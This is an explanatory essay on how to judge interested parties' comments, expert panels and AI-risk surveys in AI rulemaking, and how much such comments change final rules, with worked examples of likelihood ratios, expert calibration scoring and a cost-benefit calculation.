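| One firm says "high" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
| An independent expert says "high" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 47% |
| One firm says "low" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| An independent expert says "low" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 9% |
| Ten firms, each judging for itself, say "high" | 0.60 | 0.11 | 5.6 | 58% |
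| Ten copies of one association's letter say "high" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |

A firm's complaint about the cost of a proposed AI rule is weak evidence, because the firm would probably have complained even if the cost were low. But if the firm says the cost is low, against its own interest, that is more convincing than the same statement from an independent expert.

The last two rows differ only in whether the firms formed their views independently. Most real groups of firms fall somewhere in between, since they may share a trade association, a law firm or a cost study. Once a reader has found such a link, counting the group as one opinion is usually more accurate than counting it as ten.

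The estimate depends heavily on the 0.80 chance that the firm would complain wrongly. If that chance were 0.50, the ratio would be 1.9 and the estimate would rise to 32%. The commenter's record gives some idea of the right number. For example, if an association has called every rule too expensive for 20 years, the same complaint about a new rule gives the agency almost no information.

A reader can also misjudge whether a statement goes against the commenter's interest. In the AI Action Plan docket, Anthropic asked for compulsory testing, which it would have to pay for. But a company that already tests its models would lose less than a rival that doesn't, and might even benefit from the rule. The request is therefore weaker evidence than it first looks, though still better than a complaint about costs would be.

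### Why exact figures mean so little

The firm in the example complains at a fixed rate, but real firms adapt to their readers. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models what economists call cheap talk, in which a well-informed sender wants something different from the reader and faces no penalty for lying. In the model, the sender can credibly tell the reader only which range the truth falls in.

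Suppose a rule could cost anything from zero to $100 million, with every figure equally likely, and a firm wants the agency to believe the cost is $10 million higher than it is. If the agency accepted the firm's exact figure, the firm would add $10 million. If the agency subtracted $10 million, the firm would add $20 million. The firm would offset any such correction, so the agency can never trust an exact figure.

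The agency can trust a rough cost estimate from the firm. Suppose the firm can say only that its cost is "below $30 million" or "above $30 million", and the agency responds by guessing the middle of the range, $15 million or $65 million. If the true cost is $25 million, the firm wants the agency to believe $35 million. That is closer to $15 million than to $65 million, so the firm truthfully says "below". If the true cost is $35 million, the firm prefers the higher guess and truthfully says "above".

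A smaller conflict allows more detail. If the firm wanted to add only $5 million, it could credibly report which of three ranges applied, divided at about $13 million and $47 million. If it wanted to add $25 million or more, nothing it said would be informative. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, complete honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, and talk conveys no information when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

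When an interested commenter gives an unsupported cost of $41.3 million, a reader should take it to mean "fairly expensive" at most, because the decimal place adds no information.

### Facts that a commenter can hide but not invent

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom assumed that a seller can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this model at one end of a range and cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, at the other. Comments to agencies fall in between, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about an important fact is a crime, but the law hardly applies to forecasts and opinions.

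If commenters can't lie, a sceptical reader can get them to reveal nearly everything. Suppose five firms have each studied what a reporting rule would cost them, and found costs of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million. All of them want the cost to look high. The agency knows that the studies exist but hasn't seen them, so it assumes the average, $3 million, for any firm that stays silent. The $4 million and $5 million firms therefore publish their studies. The agency now assumes $2 million for the other three, so the $3 million firm publishes, and then the $2 million firm does. Only the $1 million firm stays silent, and the agency can infer from this that its cost is the lowest.

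Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker needs rivals to argue with each other. One who understands the subject and knows what each party wants may not need them. For a naive or poorly informed decision maker, competition between interested parties is generally not enough. But it can make up for the decision maker's ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side will want to publish what the other would like to hide, or if the decision maker is trying to serve the parties' own welfare.

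### Do AI dockets meet these conditions?

An agency can draw conclusions from what a commenter leaves out only if it knows that the evidence exists. It can expect a company's accounts to contain something about compliance costs. But nobody outside an AI developer has a full list of the safety tests it has run, so a missing result is hard to notice. The reporting rule BIS proposed in 2024 would have helped by requiring developers to report the results of their safety testing.

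The agency must also know what each commenter wants, but funding is often hidden. Asking more people doesn't necessarily solve this. Thordal-Le Quement modelled a reader who pays to consult one expert after another, without knowing which are honest and which want to push the decision in one direction. Biased experts imitate honest ones so that the reader will stop asking. The reader can end up worse off when there are more experts, when experts are more trustworthy on average, or when asking becomes cheaper.

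The condition that varies most between AI dockets is whether commenters have opposing interests. Copyright dockets come closest to the ideal, because publishers and AI developers both have money and lawyers, and each side has good reason to expose the other's mistakes. An agency can learn a lot by reading what each says about the other's figures.

The people whom a rule on dangerous AI systems might save don't know who they are, unlike the companies that would pay for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an international survey of AI experts, found that the panel rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. These people rarely have a lobbyist. Nonprofits speak for some of them but have seldom seen the companies' internal evidence. In such a docket, the agency has to scrutinise the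 companies' claims itself, because no opponent will do it.

### How many AI experts are independent?

Agencies often turn to outside experts to make up for a lack of opposing comments, but many AI experts have worked for AI companies or taken their money. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau employment records. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found a major shift of AI talent towards the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020.

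Published AI research appears to have become less dependent on industry. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), the share of papers at leading AI conferences with industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) also found that fewer papers at five AI conferences had industry authors than at the peak in 2018–2021. But companies may be publishing less of their work, and the funding figure counts only funding that authors acknowledge in their papers.

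Many authors disclose too little about their industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) checked papers in that neighbouring field against public records and found that 49% had industry ties the authors could have disclosed. Readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%, so about 29 of every 80 papers that looked independent had industry ties. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) found that some authors named their industry funder but still declared no competing interests.

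None of these studies measures how much stock people own. A professor who kept stock after leaving an AI company may have more money at stake than one with a research grant, but neither a list of employers nor a funding statement would show that stock.

The EU has appointed a scientific panel, made up mostly of academics, to advise on enforcing the AI Act. The European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) bars members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare their interests, which the Commission publishes. The ban doesn't mention past employment, so the declarations have to reveal that.

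### Insiders and outsiders

A rule that excluded everyone with an industry tie would exclude most of the people who know how the newest AI systems work. Employees see models before release, know how long a safety test takes, and hear about failures that are never made public. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists who considered experts with deep knowledge of both AI and a field such as cybersecurity very rare. Excluding some of them under a conflict-of-interest rule would be a real loss.

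Insiders have salaries and often shares that depend on the company's success, and they may sincerely come to see its risks as manageable. This can bias their advice even if they don't lie. An outsider can also ask questions that would be awkward for an employee.

Some workshop participants wanted developers to produce at least a basic model of the risks and outside evaluators to challenge it with their own information. Participants also said that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit that developer.

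Insiders who comment on a rule are the best source for facts about their own systems, such as what a test costs or how often a safeguard fails, and an agency can ask them for records. Their opinion on whether the rule is worth its cost deserves no extra weight, because that judgement also depends on other people's losses.

An expert's fame is also a poor substitute for independence. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has spent decades testing experts, wrote in Resources that good expert forecasting "does not correlate with citations, status, or blue ribbons".

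### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Cooke's alternative is to test experts and give more weight to those who do well. He developed the method, known as the Classical Model, in the 1980s, and analysts have used it on nuclear safety, volcanoes and food poisoning.

1. The analyst writes seed questions. These come from the experts' field and have answers that the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't.

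2. For each seed question, and for each question that the decision depends on, every expert gives three numbers: a low one that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle one, and a high one that they think has a 5% chance of being too low.

3. The analyst counts where the true answers to the seed questions fell. For a perfect judge of uncertainty, about 5% would fall below the low number, 45% between the low and the middle, 45% between the middle and the high, and 5% above the high number.

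4. The calibration score is the probability that a perfect judge would do at least this badly by chance. It comes from a chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom on the statistic 2M × Σ s ln(s ÷ p). M is the number of seed questions, s is the share of answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and p is the expected share.

5. The information score rewards narrow ranges. It is Σ p ln(p ÷ r), averaged over the questions, where r is the share of the whole scale that each interval covers.

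6. Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight.

The table scores two invented experts on ten questions, with every answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Typical answer (low, middle, high) | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
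| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Calibration × information | 0.46 | 0.002 |

The confident expert's ranges are half as wide as the cautious expert's but miss the truth six times out of ten, so the cautious expert gets more than 99% of the weight. Many real experts resemble the confident one. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level.

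Cooke and colleagues also tested the weights on seed questions they hadn't used to calculate them. Weighted panels had a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration was slightly worse. In another test, they randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel. The real experts differed from each other far more than the shuffled ones, so some people are better at estimating than others.

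An agency could get most of the improvement without performance weights by asking its experts for ranges and combining the ranges equally. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but combining their full ranges with equal weights gave a middle estimate close to 200. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging middle estimates was 1.46 times the error from combining full ranges equally, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights.

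These results come from the method's inventor and his colleagues. Hanea and Nane, who also favour the method, acknowledge in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (2021) that some specialists reject it and that equal weights often do just as well for a single best estimate. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, seven experts each went from no weight to all of it depending on which seed questions the researchers used. The statistics assume that the seed questions are independent of each other, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for when they aren't.

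Seed questions, which test experts against known answers, measure skill, but they reveal bias only if the expert has a similar stake in the answers. An engineer at an AI company has no reason to distort an answer about last year's electricity use and may score very well on such questions, but could still skew an estimate that affects the company. For interested commenters, the best seed questions may be about their own past predictions. An agency could compare a trade association's predictions of what earlier rules would cost with what they actually cost.

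### Asking experts about rare AI harms

Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for most workshops. They prefer questions about upcoming events in the experts' own subject, and treat questions about known facts from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. For a disaster that has never happened, questions of the second kind may be the only ones available.

Waiting for results doesn't help a reader much in deciding which expert is right. Suppose one expert gives a 21.5% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years, another gives 1%, and the reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 0.785 ÷ 0.99, or 0.79, so the reader's confidence in the first expert falls only from 50% to 44%. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with floods, where insurers can check their models against long records.

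Researchers have so far worked around the problem. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses panels of language models to estimate risks and tests them on related questions that have checkable answers. Jackson and colleagues see promise in such panels but worry about circularity, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how better AI would help attackers, and one ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), takes the median answer between rounds, which limits the influence of one extreme expert but gives careless and careful experts the same weight.

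In the largest recent study, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw anonymous summaries of everyone's answers and could revise their own, a procedure known as the Delphi method. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of risk. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to about 12% if governments and companies took practical precautions.

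An agency should not treat the panel's estimates as measured probabilities, and the researchers say the same. Its members had no tested record as forecasters, and some had volunteered. They rated only the risks they knew best, which may also be the ones that worry them most. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, so an expert could predict a catastrophe from financial losses without expecting any deaths.

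Saeri and colleagues argue that anonymous, combined answers limit the effect of individual interests. This works when the panelists' interests point in different directions, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of the panel shares, whether it comes from working for AI companies or from a career spent warning about them.

The panel also overlaps with other expert groups. The paper's many co-authors include its members, four people who wrote the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, and the chair and vice-chair of the EU's scientific panel. Agreement among these groups is therefore stronger evidence than ten copies of one letter, but weaker than agreement among ten independent firms.

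A second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), collected answers in May and June 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate on past forecasts. The question was whether AI would cause an event by the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage.

| Group | Median chance by 2050 |
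|---|---|
| AI experts | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 70% |
| General public | 35% |

Both expert groups put the chance of such an event by 2031 at no more than one in four. The other panel's 21.5% is hard to reconcile with that, because it covers only one of 24 types of risk, over a slightly shorter period and with a far higher death toll. The surveys differ in who answered, whether researchers took the mean or the median, and whether damage to democracy counted. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that little evidence supports such probabilities, and recommends that policymakers also use other ways of expressing uncertainty.

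Most of the superforecasters don't depend on the AI industry or AI safety funding for a living, yet they rated the risk slightly higher than the experts did. The experts' figure is therefore less likely to reflect their own interests. This doesn't show that the figure is right, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

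## Whose comments change the rules

A comment can influence a rule much more or much less than it deserves to. Researchers have studied this influence for about three decades, mostly by recording what commenters asked for and checking whether the final rule changed to match. Nearly all the large studies cover environmental, financial and workplace rules, because few AI dockets have ended in a binding rule.

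### Businesses, campaigns and coalitions

The best-known early result is from Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), which covers about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other commenters. Most of these rules were not very contentious, so the result may not hold for rules the public fights over.

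Balla, Beck and colleagues studied more contentious cases in *Lost in the Flood?*. They took 22 Obama-era EPA rules that had each drawn at least one mass comment campaign, 1,049 campaigns in all. For comparison, they drew up to 20 letters per rule from companies and other organisations, for a total of 417. Coders recorded whether each final rule was stricter than, looser than or the same as the proposal on five points, including how many businesses it covered, how tight its limits were and when it took effect. They then compared those changes with what each campaign or letter had requested.

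| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' letters |
|---|---|---|
| EPA mentioned it at least once in its written reply | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of mentions | 3 | 14 |
| Average share of points on which the rule matched the request | 26% | 42% |

EPA acknowledged the comment campaigns but rarely did what they asked. The number of people who signed a campaign had almost no correlation (0.01) with how closely the final rule matched its requests.

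The gap between 26% and 42% is harder to interpret. Regulated industries sent 81% of the organisations' letters, while groups that favour strict rules ran 68% of the campaigns. When Balla and colleagues controlled for who was behind each comment, the difference between campaigns and letters was no longer statistically reliable. Industry's own campaigns matched the final rule on 39% of points, against 16% for campaigns by environmental groups and their allies. That is surprising because the president broadly agreed with the environmental groups. One possible reason is that the proposals already favoured these groups and their campaigns asked for more.

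Judge-Lord objects that this design compares the Sierra Club's form letters with its lawyers' technical comments, although both belong to the same lobbying effort. *Policy Influence* therefore scores whole coalitions. Judge-Lord sampled 31 rules that had attracted a mass campaign and 45 on which the same organisations had commented without such a campaign. Coders compared each group's demands with the final rule and gave a score from 2 (most demands met) to −2 (the rule moved the opposite way).

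For example, 15 environmental organisations gathered about 944,000 comments on the 2015 rule defining which waters federal law protects. They got some of what they wanted and scored 1. A three-member environmental coalition that ran no campaign also scored 1, on a 2008 proposal for measuring fine particles in air. The 129 members of an industry coalition scored −1 on the same proposal. Six state regulators asked only for a delay, got it and scored 2.

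Supporting the proposal was the best predictor of success across the whole sample. Supporters scored about 1.5 points higher than opponents, other things being equal. Doubling the number of organisations in a coalition was associated with a gain of about 0.2 points. Business-led coalitions did not do reliably better or worse than others, which differs from Yackee and Yackee's result.

Public interest coalitions that ran a campaign scored about a point lower than those that didn't, and the same organisation did worse on rules where it campaigned than on rules where it didn't. Judge-Lord doesn't conclude that campaigns backfire, because groups may campaign when they expect to lose.

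The chapter's model doesn't support the further claim in its abstract that coalitions do better when they enlist more members of Congress. Each additional supportive legislator is associated with a gain of 0.01 points, well within the margin of error. In *Why Comment?*, a study of the SEC's rules from 2010 to 2022, Kinnard (2026) found that the agency cited legislators' comments more when the comments were better, and did not favour committee chairs or members of the majority party.

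Money and expertise seem to matter more than the number of signatures. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied the organisations that lobbied on financial rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis. Wealthy organisations were much more likely to comment, and more likely to influence the rules. A rich bank can pay lawyers to draft a usable clause, so wealth may help by producing better letters. Even then, the effect on the rule would be the same, and a poorer group with an equally good point may never write it down. Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* fits this account. In 182 rulemakings, community groups living near pollution and tribal governments were among the least likely to get what they asked for, but substantive change was more likely when public interest law organisations raised the same concerns.

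### Counting changes one requirement at a time

A rule can contain hundreds of separate requirements, so a single score for the whole rule hides most of them. Several researchers have used software to track the binding text in more detail.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, not heeding* (2026), which Fan and Yao summarise, covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change in the binding text. Some studies use a count of citations as a sign of influence, but the count mostly measures replies rather than changes to the rules. Agencies may still have considered the comments they cited without changing the text, because the law requires them to answer significant comments and the answer may be a good reason for refusing.

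Spangher and colleagues reached a similar figure with a different method. A language model classified agencies as agreeing with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreeing with 11% and disagreeing with 35%. Commenters' own wording appeared in the final text for 11% of the comments matched to a provision that the agency modified, and for 26% of those matched to a provision it added. These two percentages leave out provisions that stayed the same, so they overstate a commenter's overall chance of success. People who checked 70 of the model's labels for borrowed wording confirmed 80% of them.

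An older study of economically important rules, *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance much less often. Agencies answered legal objections at greater length than others but rarely changed the policy because of them.

All these figures need a baseline, because agencies rewrite a lot of text anyway. Leahey's estimate is in the paper's title, *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. Fan and Yao found that 46% of EPA's requirements survived unchanged, and Spangher and colleagues put survival at 57% across many agencies. The estimates depend on how similar two sentences must be to count as the same. In Fan and Yao's data, one choice about how to treat renumbered sections moved the share of substantially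 modified requirements from 27% to 62%.

Fan and Yao's main test compares the requirements that drew comments with those that didn't. They selected 36 EPA rules, extracted 12,243 proposed requirements from the 29 that yielded any, and used a language model to match the requirements with 70,075 comments. EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest.

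A gap of that size could appear even if comments had no effect. In this invented example, an agency rewrites most of one rule and little of another, and ignores the comments on both.

| | Requirements many people addressed | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A, heavily rewritten | 72 of 90 revised (80%) | 240 of 300 revised (80%) |
| Rule B, lightly edited | 12 of 30 revised (40%) | 280 of 700 revised (40%) |
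| Both rules together | 84 of 120 revised (70%) | 520 of 1,000 revised (52%) |

Within each rule, comments make no difference. The gap appears in the last row because people commented mostly on the rule that the agency was going to rewrite anyway.

To guard against this, Fan and Yao also compared requirements within the same rule. Across all rules, the odds of revision were about 2.1 times as high for heavily discussed requirements. Within a rule, the ratio fell to 1.54 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). The sample had only 168 heavily discussed requirements, too few to tell whether the true effect is zero or large.

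Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 requirements (5.6%), so most of EPA's revisions were to requirements that nobody had mentioned. Fan and Yao take this as evidence that comments are not the main cause of changes. This evidence is weaker than it seems because only about a third of the comments in these dockets had usable text, and many of the rest were attachments sent by organisations. A single successful objection to a definition can also force an agency to rewrite dozens of requirements that no commenter discussed.

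Support or opposition from commenters made no clear difference to whether EPA revised a requirement. It revised 62% of requirements with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter. Many requirements had both, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that agencies decide by counting comments for and against.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Suppose a trade association asks for a later deadline and the final rule has one. The agency may have agreed with the association, but its own engineers may instead have found that the first date was impossible, or the White House budget office may have insisted on a delay when it reviewed the rule. A court decision or a new president can also lead to a later deadline.

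Commenters also choose what to ask for. An experienced lobbyist may request changes the agency is already considering, and so appear to win often. Another may ask for twice what the client needs, and coders will record the resulting compromise as a partial defeat even if it meets the client's needs.

Much influence happens before an agency publishes its proposal. If a company persuades staff while they are drafting, it would want nothing to change afterwards. This may partly explain why supporters of proposals did so well in Judge-Lord's sample. A study of changes between the proposed and final rule would miss the company's main success.

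Another limitation is that Judge-Lord's sample includes only proposals that became final rules, so it doesn't count opponents as winners when they stopped a rule altogether.

Some matches between a comment and a final rule are much better evidence of influence than others. Suppose an agency would narrow a rule's scope half the time without any comments, and 70% of the time if a commenter had persuaded it. Seeing the narrower scope then multiplies the odds of influence by only 1.4, the likelihood ratio. An oddly specific rewording that one company proposed might have a 2% chance of appearing by itself and a 30% chance if the company persuaded the agency, which gives a ratio of 15. These numbers are invented, but they show why one borrowed sentence can be stronger evidence of influence than a general change of direction. The evidence is stronger still if the agency credits the commenter in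 its explanation.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California has one of the few AI rulemakings that has gone from a draft through comments and revisions to a binding result. In November 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency formally proposed rules for businesses that use software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The package also required risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. State law requires agencies to answer every objection or recommendation about a proposal, so the record is easier to follow than most federal ones.

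The draft covered software that replaced a human decision or "substantially facilitated" one. It also gave people rights over some targeted advertising and the use of their data to train certain AI systems. Business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted the rules to cover only decisions made without real human involvement. They asked the agency to drop the provisions on advertising and AI training, and argued that it was exceeding its legal authority. Consumer groups and unions wanted to keep the broad version.

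The agency published a much narrower text in May 2025, and its board adopted the rules that July.

| | First draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Replaces or substantially facilitates a human decision | Replaces or substantially replaces a human decision |
| Targeted advertising | Covered by the automated-decision duties | Removed from them |
| AI training | Covered by the automated-decision duties | Removed from them |
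| Estimated first-year cost, whole package | About $3.5 billion | About $1.2 billion |
| Estimated first-year cost, automated-decision part | $834 million | $143 million |

Staff expected about 90% of the businesses originally covered by the automated-decision part to fall outside it. The lower cost mostly reflects this smaller scope, so it doesn't show that the agency accepted industry's criticism of its arithmetic. The people the excluded businesses make decisions about also lost the draft's protections.

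In its written reasons, the agency presented many of the cuts as a way to simplify compliance for now. It didn't concede that it had lacked the authority to go further. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the automated-decision duties.

The changes closely follow what business commenters requested, and the new wording on human decisions is specific enough to be some evidence that their comments had an effect. But the agency was also under other pressure. One board member, Alastair Mactaggart, had voted against sending out the first draft because he thought it went too far. State legislators criticised the proposal, and Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency in April 2025, shortly before the narrower text appeared. Business groups may have encouraged some of that criticism, which would be a form of business influence separate from the comments. Industry got most of what it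 wanted, but how much its comments contributed is unknown.

### The AI Action Plan and its comments

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the best-known federal AI document to follow a large number of public comments. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with the 755 comments from organisations.

| Subject | What organisations asked for | What the plan contains |
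|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | A very common request | New investment |
| Data centres and electricity | A frequent request | Support, with faster permits and fewer environmental rules |
| The AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Many wanted to keep or build on it | Kept, without its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
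| "Woke AI" | Few raised it | A top priority |
| Copyright | Many raised it, as did nearly all the individuals | Nothing |
| A national privacy law | A frequent request | Nothing |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many wanted them | Very little |

The plan matched commenters' requests mainly where the administration had already taken a position. President Trump had signed two executive orders on AI education and job training before the plan came out, and the White House had been promoting investment in data centres and power. The request for information came from an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Commenters who wanted something the administration had not already favoured, such as safeguards, mostly didn't get it.

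Some of the omissions have other explanations. The plan generally avoids legislative proposals, and only Congress could pass a privacy law. Trump did say in a speech announcing the plan that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation.

IAPP's sorting is also open to question. It lists the plan's pressure on states with strict AI laws among the ideas that went beyond the comments. But OpenAI, Meta and several trade associations had asked for federal law to override state AI laws or for a single national standard. The plan told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out some federal money, a weaker measure with the same aim. This could count as a failure for the companies if only the exact request matters, or as a partial success if the direction does. IAPP gives no counts for its themes, so readers can't check how common a "frequent" request was.

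More than 9,000 individuals commented, nearly all of them worried about copyright, according to IAPP, but the plan doesn't mention copyright. This at least shows that the number of comments alone didn't decide the plan's contents.

### Consultations in three countries

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined how three governments publicised their public consultations on AI, who answered, and whether each government showed that it had used the answers.

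| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Open model weights | National AI roadmap |
| Time to comment | About nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments had informed and consulted the public, but rated none of them "responsive". In Colombia, the clearest case, the science ministry closed the consultation on February 6, 2024 and published the final roadmap six days later, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but it didn't mark any resulting changes in the final document.

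The verdict on Australia looks harsh. In January 2024, its government published an interim response that linked public concerns to planned measures and replied to particular submissions. It also set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards, after commenters had called for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge this but don't say how much policy would have had to change for a government to pass.

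In the American case, two ways of judging commenters' influence lead to different conclusions. The Commerce Department's NTIA recommended monitoring open models without immediate restrictions, and anonymous commenters had strongly favoured open models. A researcher who compared requests with outcomes would count that as a success for those commenters. Aaronson and Moreno looked for evidence that NTIA had used the comments, found too little, and called the agency unresponsive. NTIA may have agreed with the commenters without being influenced by them.

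All three were consultations without a binding rule, so the governments had no duty like the American one to answer significant comments. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens in a formal rulemaking.

### Influence outside the docket

The Australian consultation also shows that a public file can be incomplete. Of the 510 written submissions, 447 are public, but the government also held three ministerial roundtables with 64 participants and eight other roundtables with 140. It released no details about the participants, so Aaronson and Moreno could not find out who attended, and the participants' employers are unknown too. Nothing suggests that the roundtables decided the policy, but a researcher who found that the published submissions had little effect could not rule out that the roundtables had more.

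American agencies also meet companies before and during a rulemaking. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, cite research showing that organised interests have extensive influence before and during the formal comment stage. They also describe very long comments that appear aimed at "packing the record" for a later lawsuit. Such a comment may help in court years after the agency has rejected it, even though it would look like a failure in a comparison of the draft and final rules.

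Some of these contacts are on the public record. The White House office that reviews major rules publishes a list of its meetings with outsiders, including who came and any documents they left. Agencies sometimes add notes of their own meetings to the docket. Federal lobbying reports name the agencies a lobbyist contacted. A reader who wants to know why a rule changed can compare the dates of these contacts with the dates of the drafts. A meeting shortly before a change is a reason to ask the agency for its records, but, like a matching comment, it doesn't prove influence, because the agency may already have been planning the change.

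## Turning comments into a judgement about risk

After sorting a docket and checking its main claims, a reader still has to decide whether the rule is worth having. The claims are hard to add up when one commenter estimates a cost, another describes an accident, and a third doubts that the rule would work. Putting them all into one calculation makes them comparable and shows which ones the decision depends on.

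### The risk question

A risk question names a harmful event, its chance of happening in a year, the damage it would do, the share of that damage the rule would prevent, and the yearly cost of the rule:

net benefit per year = chance × damage × share prevented − cost

In this invented example, an agency wants AI developers to report serious failures of their systems to a government office, which would warn other developers about the same weakness. Commenters on both sides accept a 5% chance each year of a failure that does $2 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. They disagree about what share of that damage the rule would prevent and how much the rule would cost.

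| Quantity | Source | Figure | Money at stake | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prevented | Independent researchers | 20% ($20 million a year) | None found | Results of accident reporting in aviation |
| Share prevented | Developers | 2% ($2 million a year) | Would have to report | A statement that most failures are one-offs |
| Cost | Independent researchers | $8 million a year | None found | Hours and wages for each report |
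| Cost | Developers | $30 million a year | Would pay it | A trade association's survey, without the answers |

Each claim belongs under one quantity. For example, a developer might write that engineers would fill in forms instead of fixing faults. This is a claim about cost if the firm would hire more staff to do the forms, and about the share prevented if it wouldn't. Counting it under both would exaggerate the case against the rule. A claim that the rule would hurt innovation can't go in the table until somebody says by how much.

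Keeping the two sides' figures apart is more useful than averaging them. The average is 11% prevented at a cost of $19 million and a loss of $8 million a year. The next table gives the net benefit for every combination.

| | Cost $8 million (independent) | Cost $30 million (developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents 20% (independent) | +$12 million | −$10 million |
| Prevents 2% (developers) | −$6 million | −$28 million |

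The rule is worth its cost only if the independent researchers are right about both quantities and the developers are wrong about both. The decision therefore depends on two claims from the developers, who would have to obey the rule and gave no data for either claim.

An agency that thought each side equally likely to be right would drop the rule. The rule's expected gain would reach zero only if the agency were about 70% confident in each independent figure. The likelihood ratios described earlier are one way to estimate that confidence.

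### Which evidence to ask for first

The same table can be used to estimate the value of missing evidence. Suppose the agency considers each side equally likely to be right about each quantity, and can settle one quantity before deciding. If it learns that the cost is $8 million, the rule either gains $12 million or loses $6 million a year, an average gain of $3 million, so the agency adopts it. If it learns that the cost is $30 million, it drops the rule. The two costs are equally likely, so knowing the cost is worth $1.5 million a year on average. By the same calculation, knowing the share prevented is worth $0.5 million a year.

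The agency should therefore start by asking the trade association for its cost data, including the survey answers, the hours and wages behind them, and the reporting that firms already do for customers or insurers. Then it should ask developers for their failure records, to see how often a serious failure repeated a fault that another company already knew about. If one in 50 did, the developers' 2% looks right.

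The 5% needs checking too, even though nobody disputes it, because both sides may have copied it from the same survey. On the independent figures, the rule breaks even at a 2% yearly chance, so if the true chance were 1%, the rule would lose money on every combination.

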